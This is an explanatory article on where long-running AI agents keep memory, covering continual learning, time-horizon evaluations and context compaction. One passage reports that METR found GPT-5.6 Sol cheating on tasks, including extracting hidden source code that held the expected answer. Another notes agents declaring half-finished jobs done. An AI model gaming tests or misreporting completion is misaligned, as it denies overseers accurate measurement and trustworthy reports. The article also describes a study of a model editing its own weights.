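# Memory and Continual Learning for Long-Running AI Agents: In the Model or in the Harness?

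## What an agent remembers, and where memory can be kept

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. Its memory is whatever it keeps from that work and can use later. An agent that answers one question and stops has little need for memory, but one that works for days, or returns to the same codebase for months, would have to find out the same things repeatedly without it. Developers can keep memory in the model itself, either in the numbers set by training or in values that change as the model reads. They can also keep it in the harness, the software that runs the loop, stores files and controls what the model reads.

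A coding agent might be given two weeks to replace the payment code of a web shop. On the first day, it runs the existing tests and a whole suite fails because nobody has started the message queue, a separate program that passes data between parts of the shop. The agent starts the queue and the tests pass. It has learned to start the queue before running the payment tests, which will be useful for the remaining thirteen days if the agent remembers it.

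### Model, loop and harness

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them. In most deployed systems the weights do not change during use, so the model on day fourteen is the same as on day one, and only the text it reads differs. The context window is the text a model can read at one time, measured in tokens. Everything the model reads has to fit in it, including instructions, tool descriptions, opened files, the output of commands and the model's own earlier steps.

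The model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into action. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent loop as a cycle of perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. In the example, the harness puts the task and a list of files into the context, and the model outputs a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and appends the error messages to the context. The model reads the messages and outputs a command that starts the queue. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the harness stops it at a limit on steps, time or cost.

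One expression covers the behaviour of the whole arrangement:

P(output | weights, context)

The probability of an agent's output depends on the model's weights and the context. Individual outputs vary partly by chance, but if the agent's habits on the same kind of request differ between Monday and Friday, the weights or the context has changed. Letta, a company that builds memory software for agents, bases its product on the fact that two instances of one model with different contexts can behave as different agents with different knowledge. It calls changing the context while leaving the weights alone "learning in token space".

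The expression does not include files on a disk, so a note about the queue affects the output only after the harness has copied it into the context. External memory therefore requires a write and, later, a successful read. If the read fails, the agent behaves as if it had never taken the note.

There is one complication, which concerns internal state. Most language models are transformers, a design that computes intermediate values for every token in the context and keeps them in a cache. Those values follow entirely from the weights and the context: delete the cache, recompute it, and the same values come back. It saves work and adds no knowledge. Other designs, among them recurrent models and models with fast weights (internal values that a learned rule updates during reading), carry a state forward after the text itself has gone. AI Engineer, in its summary of a 2025 workshop by Letta,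 draws the same contrast: with an ordinary transformer, the application has to supply whatever the next call needs, because no lasting state remains inside the model. For a model that does carry a state the expression needs a third term:

P(output | weights, state, context)

All learning by an agent, however elaborate, has to change at least one of these terms.

### Four places for one fact

On day one the fact is already in the context window, because the error messages and the repair are both there, and the model can read them word for word. But two weeks of logs, files and test output can easily exceed the window, and work rarely runs as one unbroken session. In Claude Code, a coding agent, every session starts with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *How Claude remembers your project*. A new session on the second morning therefore starts without what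 the agent learned about the queue in its context.

Files are still there the next day, and Claude Code uses two kinds as memory. Users write CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions and rules. The model writes its own notes, called "auto memory". Anthropic lists build commands and debugging insights as things to keep there, so the fact about the queue fits. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes into every session. The notes belong to one repository (one project's store of code), so the line about the queue will still be there if the agent returns to the web shop next spring, but it will not appear in another client's project, where it would be irrelevant.

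A model can read a note and still not follow it. Anthropic's documentation describes both kinds of file as context, not enforced configuration, and recommends a hook for anything that must hold regardless of what the model decides. A hook is code that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each tool call. A developer could write one that blocks the test command while the queue is down, whether or not the model reads or follows the note.

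To put the fact into the weights, a developer collects examples in which the agent starts the queue first, then trains the model until it does so unprompted. The developer can adjust the main weights, or leave those fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights (LoRA is the usual method). Either way, the knowledge takes up no room in the context and needs no lookup. But the queue belongs to one web shop, and one set of main weights serves every customer. Zhou and colleagues point out that weights offer no way to tell millions of users apart, and that changing even a single fact in them risks side effects on other abilities. A separate adapter for each customer would avoid the first problem.

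The last place an agent can keep memory is the model's internal state. A model with fast weights could read the day-one logs, update its state, and still start the queue first after the harness has dropped the logs from the context. How long this lasts depends on the design and on whether the harness saves the state between sessions. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, groups internal activations, caches, adapters and weights as "parametric memory" and notes that these range from caches that vanish with the session to durable edits. Memory kept in the model is therefore not always permanent, and the model may not read what is kept in a file.

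### Long context, task state and lasting knowledge

People use the word "memory" for at least three things, and a good deal of confusion in this field comes from sliding between them.

Context length is a matter of capacity, and with a large enough window the agent could keep the whole first day in view on day three, including error messages. Han and colleagues distinguish this from memory, which in their account involves a life cycle of deciding what to store, when to update it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete. They distinguish memory from retrieval on the same grounds. Retrieval means choosing which stored items to put into the context for the current task, and a system can search documents well without keeping anything from its own work.

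The state an agent keeps through one task lets it resume work. On day nine, that might be a list of the payment modules it has already replaced, a half-finished plan and a guess about why refunds still fail. Zhou and colleagues call this "working context" and note that it changes quickly and loses its value once stale. The agent can discard nearly all of it when the project ends.

Knowledge kept across tasks should make the next project go better. The queue fact qualifies if the next project touches the same tests. This is the most demanding sense of memory and the easiest to claim on thin evidence. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of 120 professional tasks with five linked levels each, argues, in criticizing earlier tests, that an agent with persistent files can resume its work without becoming more capable, and that quizzing a model about an old conversation does not measure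 whether the answers help it do later work.

The difference between storing a fact and learning a skill applies to all of these cases. One sentence can fully record the fact about the queue. After many such mornings in many codebases, the agent might also learn to suspect a missing service whenever a batch of unrelated tests failed together, and to check for one before touching the code. This is closer to an experienced engineer's skill, and it is much less clear that a sentence can record it, because it has to work in cases that nobody has written down.

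Confusingly, agent developers also use "skill" for a kind of file. Anthropic's documentation recommends putting facts in CLAUDE.md and multi-step procedures in skill files, which the harness loads only when they are relevant. Zhou and colleagues distinguish memory from skills by function. They count a regularity in the agent's logs as memory until the harness turns it into reusable guidance, and as a skill from then on. In both usages, a skill is text that acts through the context term of the expression. Only measurement can show whether a model that reads a good procedure performs like one that has practised it.

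### Continual learning and catastrophic forgetting

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, ideally without loss of earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* gives it a compact form that fits the expression above:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the state that the harness stores (such as notes and skill files), e for the experience available at step n, and U for the rule that turns experience into a change. On day one of the example, e is the failed test run and its repair. U could append a line to the notes, which changes only s, or it could be a training run, which changes θ. A system can do both. The benchmark's experiments hold θ fixed for all 17 combinations of harness and model, so they test only learning through changes to s.

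The term "continual learning" is older than language-model agents and used to have a narrower meaning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical problem, in which tasks arrive one after another, the old data are mostly unavailable, and the model must fit each new task while keeping its total error over all tasks so far low. According to the paper, most of that work assumes that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that its results are stored in the weights, and that they come from gradient-based training on data from elsewhere. An agent that writes itself a note about a message queue violates all three assumptions. Hou and colleagues also require that continual learning change the system in a way that persists. Letting a model think longer, or sampling several answers and picking the best, can improve one reply but usually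 leaves the system unchanged afterwards, so it is not continual learning.

The classical work concentrated on the weights because of catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, then on the 17 that involve a two. The network's accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training and to zero by the fifteenth. The suspected cause was the single set of shared weights, which also lets a network generalise from its examples to new cases.

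Researchers have since found many ways to reduce the effect, though Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, still describes it as an open research problem. A text file does not have this weakness, because adding a line about the queue leaves every other line unchanged. However, the notes can grow until the useful line no longer loads, or two lines can contradict each other. Anthropic warns that the model may then follow either one.

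### Chase's three layers

Harrison Chase's April 2026 post distinguishes three layers at which an agent can learn. The model is the weights. The harness is the code that drives every instance of the agent, plus the instructions and tools that always come with it. The context is the instructions and skills that sit outside the harness and configure it. For Claude Code, the model is one of Anthropic's Claude models, the harness is the Claude Code program, and the context includes the user's CLAUDE.md and skill files.

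The layers differ in how many people a change affects. A change to the harness affects everyone who runs the agent, so it would make no sense to build a check for one web shop's queue into Claude Code itself. A change to the context can apply to one user, one team or one organisation. Changes to the model could in principle be just as specific, with an adapter for each user, but Chase says developers mostly train for the agent as a whole.

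Chase writes for LangChain, which sells harness software, and the post recommends the company's harness, Deep Agents, and LangSmith, its platform for recording what agents do. Chase's division puts two of its three layers outside the model, which suits that business, but this is no reason to reject it. Surveys by largely academic teams describe a similar movement outward from the weights, though they define the layers differently. Zhou and colleagues treat stored memory as part of the harness and use "context" for the text that the model is currently reading. *Continual Learning Exam* and Hou and colleagues also count memories and skills as parts of the harness. A CLAUDE.md file therefore belongs to the context layer in Chase's scheme but to the harness in the other three. The wider sense of "harness" works better for asking whether memory belongs in the model or outside it, because it doesn't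 put stored files in a third category.

### Where, who decides, and who has access

The question "in the model or in the harness?" is only about where memory is stored. Who decides what to store and who can read or change it later are separate choices. Existing systems already combine these choices in various ways, but people discussing agent memory often treat them as one, as if a person always wrote the file and could check it, and a developer always trained the weights.

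| Case | Where the content sits | Who decides what goes in | Who can read or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project CLAUDE.md | File | The user or the team | Anyone with access to the repository |
| Auto memory in Claude Code | File | The model | The user, on whose machine the notes sit |
| Organisation-wide CLAUDE.md | File | The IT department | Administrators; individual users cannot exclude it |
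| Ordinary fine-tuning | Weights | The developer | Whoever holds the weights can retrain them; nobody can read them as text |
| Self-edited weights | Weights | The model, with or without an outside check | As for fine-tuning |

The self-edited weights in the last row come from *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors. They gave a model access to its own 27 billion weights, to graded answers to practice maths problems, and to a programming workspace without training tools. The model could try an edit on itself up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Under an earlier protocol, with no outside check before submission, the gain was 1.1 points. Smaller models did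 badly, and the 9-billion-weight version submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero.

The experiment tested only one model family on maths problems, and it has no peer review or known replication. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate and this is not yet continual learning. The experiment does show that a model can choose a change to its own weights, a choice people tend to assume only developers make.

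Systems also differ in how much the agent decides what to store. *Continual Learning Exam* defines five tiers. At the lowest, fixed rules determine what a system keeps and how it updates, while at the next the agent makes those choices as it works. The benchmark places current products at the lowest tier, with signs of the second. Chase also distinguishes systems by when they store memories. An agent can write a note during the job, as with the queue, or a separate process can extract what seems worth keeping from the logs afterwards. In the second case, the agent that did the work may have no control over what the next session reads.

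How easily a memory can be read or removed tends to depend on where it is kept, but only loosely. Han and colleagues rate memory outside the weights as the strongest on provenance, permissions and records of deletion, and parametric memory as the weakest on audit and deletion. But an adapter's owner can remove it in one step and be sure that the model is back to its earlier weights, even though they cannot read the adapter beforehand to see whether it holds anything about a message queue or a customer's card numbers.

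## Whether missing memory is what limits the length of tasks

An agent that forgets about the message queue will lose time rediscovering it. Enough such losses could prevent an agent that can do an afternoon's work from holding a job, and some prominent people in the field think this is roughly the situation today. Others think ordinary progress will close the gap or is already closing it.

### Patel, Sutskever, Amodei and Douglas

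*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) is the best-known statement of the claim. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, and changing their instructions didn't improve them, whereas his human editors kept getting better. He compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try, then leave while the teacher writes instructions for the next. After he rewrote a few of their paragraphs in a session, the models picked up his taste, but they lost it when the session ended.

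Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that month, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that even with no further progress, companies would automate white-collar work within five years because the data is easy to collect. Patel estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as well as a person does.

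Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* counts him as agreeing with Patel, but his complaint is partly different. A model that generalises badly would get little out of even a well-kept memory, because it would struggle to apply a remembered lesson to a slightly different problem.

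Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer quotes both, along with Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who expects scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

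One way that could happen is through very long context windows. If new employees need six months to become useful, perhaps a model could keep six months of work in view. Patel (2026) considers this idea in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* and rejects it, arguing that a store that grows with every user would be too expensive and that people seem to generalise because they compress what they learn. He also quotes a later remark by Amodei that performance may degrade on long contexts when developers train a model on short ones and then serve it with longer ones. Amodei was describing a problem that more training could fix, but Patel took the remark as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't carry over to long ones by themselves.

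Patel's timeline has since shortened a great deal. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, and AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. He changed his mind in large part because of the speed of progress in mathematics. He no longer treats the lack of continual learning as a reason to expect slow progress, but he still considers it a bottleneck for ordinary jobs. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeated that missing learning abilities limit what models can do at work. His example was that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". The two views are compatible if AI research, where results are comparatively easy to check, can advance without on-the-job learning and then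 find a way to give models that ability.

Douglas's prediction runs to the end of 2026, and "satisfying" is open to interpretation. If it means models that keep learning in their weights after release, the public evidence late in the year was against him. Mint's opinion column *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* (2026) describes the weights of released models as still static, and its guess is that safety concerns are holding the labs back. If so, a lab could have a working method that outsiders haven't seen. Someone who counts memory files as continual learning could judge the prediction more favorably. But *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, which finds continual learning only in harnesses and text files, calls the results "still janky" and says Claude's memory keeps bringing up irrelevant facts.

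### A constant chance of failure

Saying that memory limits the length of tasks requires some account of why agents fail more often on longer ones. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a very simple one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every stretch of a task, however much it has already done. This is a constant hazard, and it makes success decay with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays with time:

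S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A task twice as long as h succeeds a quarter of the time. To find the 80% horizon, set S to 0.8 and solve for t:

t₈₀ = h × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.322h

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should therefore have an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. (Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours for the 80% horizon, still below the prediction.) Older models' 80% horizons were also shorter than predicted. The METR figures for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in this table come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

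| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if hazard is constant | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

The shortfall is, if anything, evidence against damage from poor memory. An agent that lost track of its work as a task went on would fail rarely at first and often later. For a given 50% horizon, that would push the 80% horizon above 5.2 hours. One would expect a shortfall if the hazard fell during a task, perhaps because the agent became familiar with the work.

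A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also produce this gap. Suppose half of the tasks suit the model, with a half-life of 64 hours, and the other half don't, with a half-life of 6 hours. Overall success then falls to 80% at just under four hours and to about 50% at 16 hours, even though the hazard is constant within each task. So the measured gap is evidence against one constant hazard for all tasks, but it can't show whether memory is a cause. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because 16 hours is a lower bound and METR considered readings beyond it unreliable with the tasks it then had.

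### How memory could lower the hazard, or raise it

The hazard only counts mistakes that sink the task, so it can be split into two parts:

hazard = (serious mistakes per hour) × (share the agent fails to recover from)

Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake every four hours and recovers from three in four. It then makes a fatal mistake every 16 hours on average, which gives it a 50% horizon of about 11 hours (16 × ln 2). If better records let it recover from seven in eight, its horizon doubles to about 22 hours, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

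Memory could both lower the rate of mistakes and improve recovery from them. A note about the queue stops the agent from misreading the same test failure on day five and "repairing" code that was never broken. A log of what it changed and why lets it return to the last good version when a repair goes wrong.

Bad memory affects the same two parts in the opposite direction. If the agent wrongly records that the queue causes the refund failures, every later session starts from that error, which would otherwise have disappeared with the context. Omissions can also do harm. Patel found that Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard for, because the explanation was lost when the harness compacted the session into a summary.

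Many failures on long tasks have little to do with memory. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, gives three typical failures on such tasks: losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done, and drifting from the goal. Better records would clearly help with the first and perhaps the third, but an agent can make the second mistake even with every test result available to it.

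### Horizons grew while the weights stayed fixed

The strongest evidence against the bottleneck claim is that horizons have grown so much without any known learning in the weights after release. METR's revised figures put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes (the table above gives the same model's result on an older set of tasks). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Mythos Preview later reached at least 16. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew more than 270-fold in about three years. A correction in March 2026 lowered some of the recent values by up to a fifth, which is small compared with this growth.

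None of these models is known to update its weights during use, so changing the weights on the job was not needed to get past whatever stopped GPT-4 after a few minutes. The figures are weaker evidence about memory in the harness. Chen and colleagues report a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, and they list how to divide credit between model and harness as an unsolved measurement problem.

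Time horizons have also become harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested on its standard harness, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In September, METR (2026) based its pre-release capability testing of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly.

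In a larger update that METR published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. This looks more like a lack of judgement than of memory, although knowing what METR would find useful presumably comes partly from having worked there.

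In a separate investigation inside Anthropic, METR found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that no observed bottleneck would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't check whether METR considered missing memory. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up.

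### Tests of single tasks and months on a job

Patel's defenders can fairly reply that the horizon figures don't show whether doing one task helps an agent do the next one better. A 16-hour horizon means that an agent can do a task that takes a skilled person two working days. But each METR task comes with its own instructions and a definite end, and the agent starts it fresh. An agent could keep getting better at such tasks without ever becoming more useful in its sixth month at a company than in its first week.

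METR's human times also leave out experience. They reflect a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Part of that difference comes from what people learn on the job.

Company data suggest that the gap is large. From figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own internal work, Naam finds 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. A tenfold difference between experts and generalists would explain much of this, but would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

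We don't know how much of the remainder is due to memory. Real work is also messy in ways that don't involve memory, and Robert Wiblin, a podcast host who has reviewed the year's evidence, calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. To isolate the effect of memory, a company would have to run the same agents on the same stream of work twice, once with their memory intact and once with it wiped before each task. Benchmarks with linked tasks, such as *Continual Learning Exam*, come closer to this comparison than horizon tests do.

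### The overhang argument

If memory is the main thing today's models lack, they may have a good deal of ability that they can't use at work, and adding memory would quickly let them use it. This idea is called a "continual learning overhang". Patel argued a version of it in 2025, expecting a sudden jump in the value of models once they could learn on the job, because copies can pool what they learn in a way that people can't. One AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy, and he thought it might become superintelligent without any further advance in algorithms.

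A sudden jump requires continual learning to arrive all at once, and Patel himself doubted that it would. He expected a broken version well before a good one, because labs have every incentive to release improvements early. Memory files and skill files are arguably such a version, and if so, companies are already gradually using up part of the overhang.

Models also need far more data than people do. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as much. One job produces very little data by comparison, so a model that learned from it as inefficiently as it did in training would gain almost nothing from nightly weight updates. But models can learn quickly from text in their context, as Patel noticed when a few rewritten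 paragraphs were enough to improve the next suggestion. The overhang would be large if a training method could make this learning last, and much smaller if learning in the weights still takes thousands of examples per lesson.

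## Fitting one long task into a limited context window

Models learn quickly from text in their context, so the simplest memory for a two-week job would be to keep everything there, including every file the agent opened, every command it ran and every error message. This works well on short jobs, but on long ones it becomes expensive, then unreliable, and it stops working once the history outgrows the window. Harnesses therefore shorten the history during the task. Any method of shortening it can lose something the agent needs later, and the loss may show up immediately or only after days.

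### The cost of keeping everything

A transformer processes a new token by comparing it with the tokens before it. For each of those earlier tokens, its cache holds two lists of numbers in every layer: a key, which determines how relevant the token is to a later one, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer (sets of keys and values that work in parallel), 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. Meta's Llama 3 70B has this shape. One token then takes

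2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. That is about 0.33 MB a token, or some 330 GB for a million tokens. The model's weights take only about 140 GB at the same precision, and all users can share them, whereas each long conversation needs its own cache. Storing each number in one byte would halve the figure. Designs with a fixed-size internal state avoid the growth, but they have to overwrite old content to make room for new.

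The agent's history also adds to the cost of every step, because the model rereads all of it with each call. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the history reaches a million tokens at step 500, and by then the model has read about 250 million tokens in total. Providers charge less for cached text. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists prices for Claude Fable 5 of $10 per million new input tokens and $1 per million cached ones. At the cached rate, the rereading alone would cost about $250, and in a job twice as long it would cost about four times as much.

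### Models use long contexts unevenly

Even when the history fits in the context window and someone is willing to pay for it, the model may not use it well. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested GPT-5 on long inputs with three kinds of question. GPT-5 could find a single phrase hidden in unrelated text even when the input was very long. It scored 44% at 131,000 tokens on OOLONG, a benchmark whose questions depend on nearly every line of the input. The hardest questions, from OOLONG-Pairs, required comparing nearly every pair of entries, and GPT-5 scored 0.1% on them at 32,000 tokens, although its window holds 272,000.

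So the length of context a model can use depends on the task. Finding one error message is an easy search for an agent. Checking whether any of its 200 edits conflicts with another is closer to the pairs task, and the agent may fail at it with most of its window still empty.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, but the problem persists. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) acknowledges that a fuller window can slightly impair performance. The technology site TNW reports in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found GPT-6 Astra worse than its predecessor at long-context reasoning.

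Chen and colleagues point out that the number of steps in a task is independent of the number of tokens a model can process at once, and that a harness can fit a long task into a short context window if it discards enough of the context along the way.

### Clearing old tool results

Most of an agent's history tends to be tool output, such as files it has opened and pages it has found. The mildest way to free space is to delete old output and keep everything else. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, describes how this works. By default, once the context passes 100,000 tokens, the harness replaces all but the three most recent tool results with a short placeholder. It keeps the record of each call and the model's own comments, so the agent can see that it once read a file and can read it again.

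The agent loses the exact content, and it notices as soon as it needs that content because it finds a placeholder instead. Usually it repeats the call. This fails when the world has changed in the meantime. At the web shop, the agent can't get the first morning's test errors again after it has started the message queue, because the same command now passes. If it wrote down its diagnosis at the time, it still has the diagnosis but can no longer check it against the original errors.

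In 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reported that this kind of clearing, which the company calls context editing, improved performance by 29% over a baseline on an internal set of search tasks. Adding a memory tool, which lets the model write files outside its context window, raised the improvement to 39%. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have run out of context.

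Search is a favorable case, since most pages an agent opens are useless to it a few minutes later. Anthropic didn't publish the baseline scores or the number of tasks, so the 29% gain could mean a few extra successes or many. If some baseline runs failed because they hit the context limit, part of the gain comes from letting runs finish, which almost any method of freeing space would do.

### One constraint through two summaries

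Clearing leaves the conversation in place, and eventually that fills the window too. Compaction replaces the whole history with a summary, and the agent continues from there. In the version He describes, compaction starts at 150,000 tokens by default. The summary covers user messages, the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and any earlier summary, so by the tenth day the agent has an instruction from the first day as a summary of a summary.

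Suppose the web shop's owner tells the agent on day one, "Don't rename any column in the refunds table until finance confirms its month-end export has run, because the export script reads the old names."

The first compaction shortens this to "Do not rename refunds columns until after the month-end export." The line is accurate but omits the confirmation and the reason. Neither seems important while the agent is working on something else, and the agent continues to behave correctly.

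When the window fills again, that line is the only information about the renames available to the model writing the new summary, alongside well over 100,000 tokens of more recent work. The model writes "Refunds column renames: planned for after month-end," which turns a prohibition into a scheduled task. Then the export slips by two days. On the first of the month, the agent sees that month-end has passed, renames the columns, and breaks the finance team's script.

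The agent never disobeyed its notes, so checking its actions against them would find nothing wrong. The loss happened during the compactions, but it had no effect until the export was late. By then the original sentence was gone from the context, and the agent could not recover it unless the harness had kept a full log.

Even a small chance of losing a constraint at each compaction adds up over a long task. If a constraint has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction (an invented figure), it has about a 90% chance of surviving two. A job that produces two million tokens of history would go through about 13 compactions at the default setting, and the constraint would have a roughly even chance of surviving them all.

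Developers can reduce the risk by replacing the summarizer's default instructions, as he recommends, with ones that say what to keep for the job. *ACON*, a 2025 method by Minki Kang and colleagues, automates this. It collects tasks on which an agent succeeds with its full history but fails with the compressed version, has a model work out what the compression left out, and rewrites the instructions to keep that information. The researchers reported 26 to 54% lower peak token use with most of the performance preserved. The method can only learn from losses that caused a failure in its training examples, so the summarizer might still drop an unusual constraint like the one about the finance export.

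### Folding, sub-agents and fresh starts

Compaction cuts the history wherever the window fills, which may be in the middle of a repair, while folding cuts it at the end of a sub-task. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an earlier method called Context-Folding, in which the agent opens a branch for a sub-task and, when the work is done, replaces the branch with a brief summary. Its developers trained the model to do this, but a harness can also instruct a model to. Folding usually preserves the result of the sub-task and mostly loses details of how the agent reached it. This causes problems when a later sub-task depends on one of those details. For example, if the agent has folded away three failed attempts to fix the refunds, it may try one of them again the following week.

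The main agent can also hand a sub-task to a sub-agent, another instance of a model that works in a separate context window and sends back a report. This keeps the intermediate work out of the main window, but information can be lost in both directions. The main agent may leave the ban on renaming columns out of its instructions, and the sub-agent may leave something odd it found in a configuration file out of its report. Such losses usually show up when the main agent combines the results, which is sooner than details lost through summarizing do. Sharing notes helps. In Arcgentica, a harness for puzzle games that Fox and colleagues used as a comparison, four specialized sub-agents write their hypotheses and findings to a common database.

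For projects that span many windows, *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) proposes a different arrangement, with two agents that differ only in their opening instructions. An initializer runs once, writing a script that starts the software, a progress file, and a list of features to build, each marked as failing. It saves everything in version control. Each later session starts a coding agent with an empty context. The agent reads the progress file and the record of recent changes, checks that the software still works, builds and tests one feature, and leaves the code in working order with a note for the next session.

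Anthropic designed this to prevent two failures it had seen in agents that relied on compaction. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving the next agent to guess what had happened, or they declared a partly finished project done. In the company's example, a copy of its own chat website, the list had more than 200 features, and the agent could change only whether each one was marked as passing. A coding agent can't easily lose track of a feature on this list, however often the harness wipes its context. Anything nobody wrote down is lost when the session ends, and the next agent may spend its first hour rediscovering it. Anthropic gave no success rates, so it is hard to say how much better the design is than compaction alone.

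### Keeping everything in a file and searching it with code

All the methods so far require someone to decide in advance what will matter. The alternative is to keep the full record outside the context and let the model write programs to search it.

Zhang and colleagues' recursive language model (RLM) keeps long inputs out of the model's context. The harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model the text's length and opening. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, and the code can call a model again on any slice. Because these calls can run in a loop, twenty lines of code can send a thousand slices to separate calls, whereas an agent that writes out each request to a sub-agent will manage only a few. The harness also limits how much printed output returns to the main context. The RLM prompt used in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional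 Generalizers* (2026) gives this limit as about 20,000 characters and instructs the model to pass longer text to sub-calls, each of which can read about 500,000 characters.

These scores are percentages, with GPT-5 as the main model. OpenCode is an ordinary coding agent, which here was given the input in a file.

| Method | Questions about code | Research across 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
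|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM without sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM with one level of sub-calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM with up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

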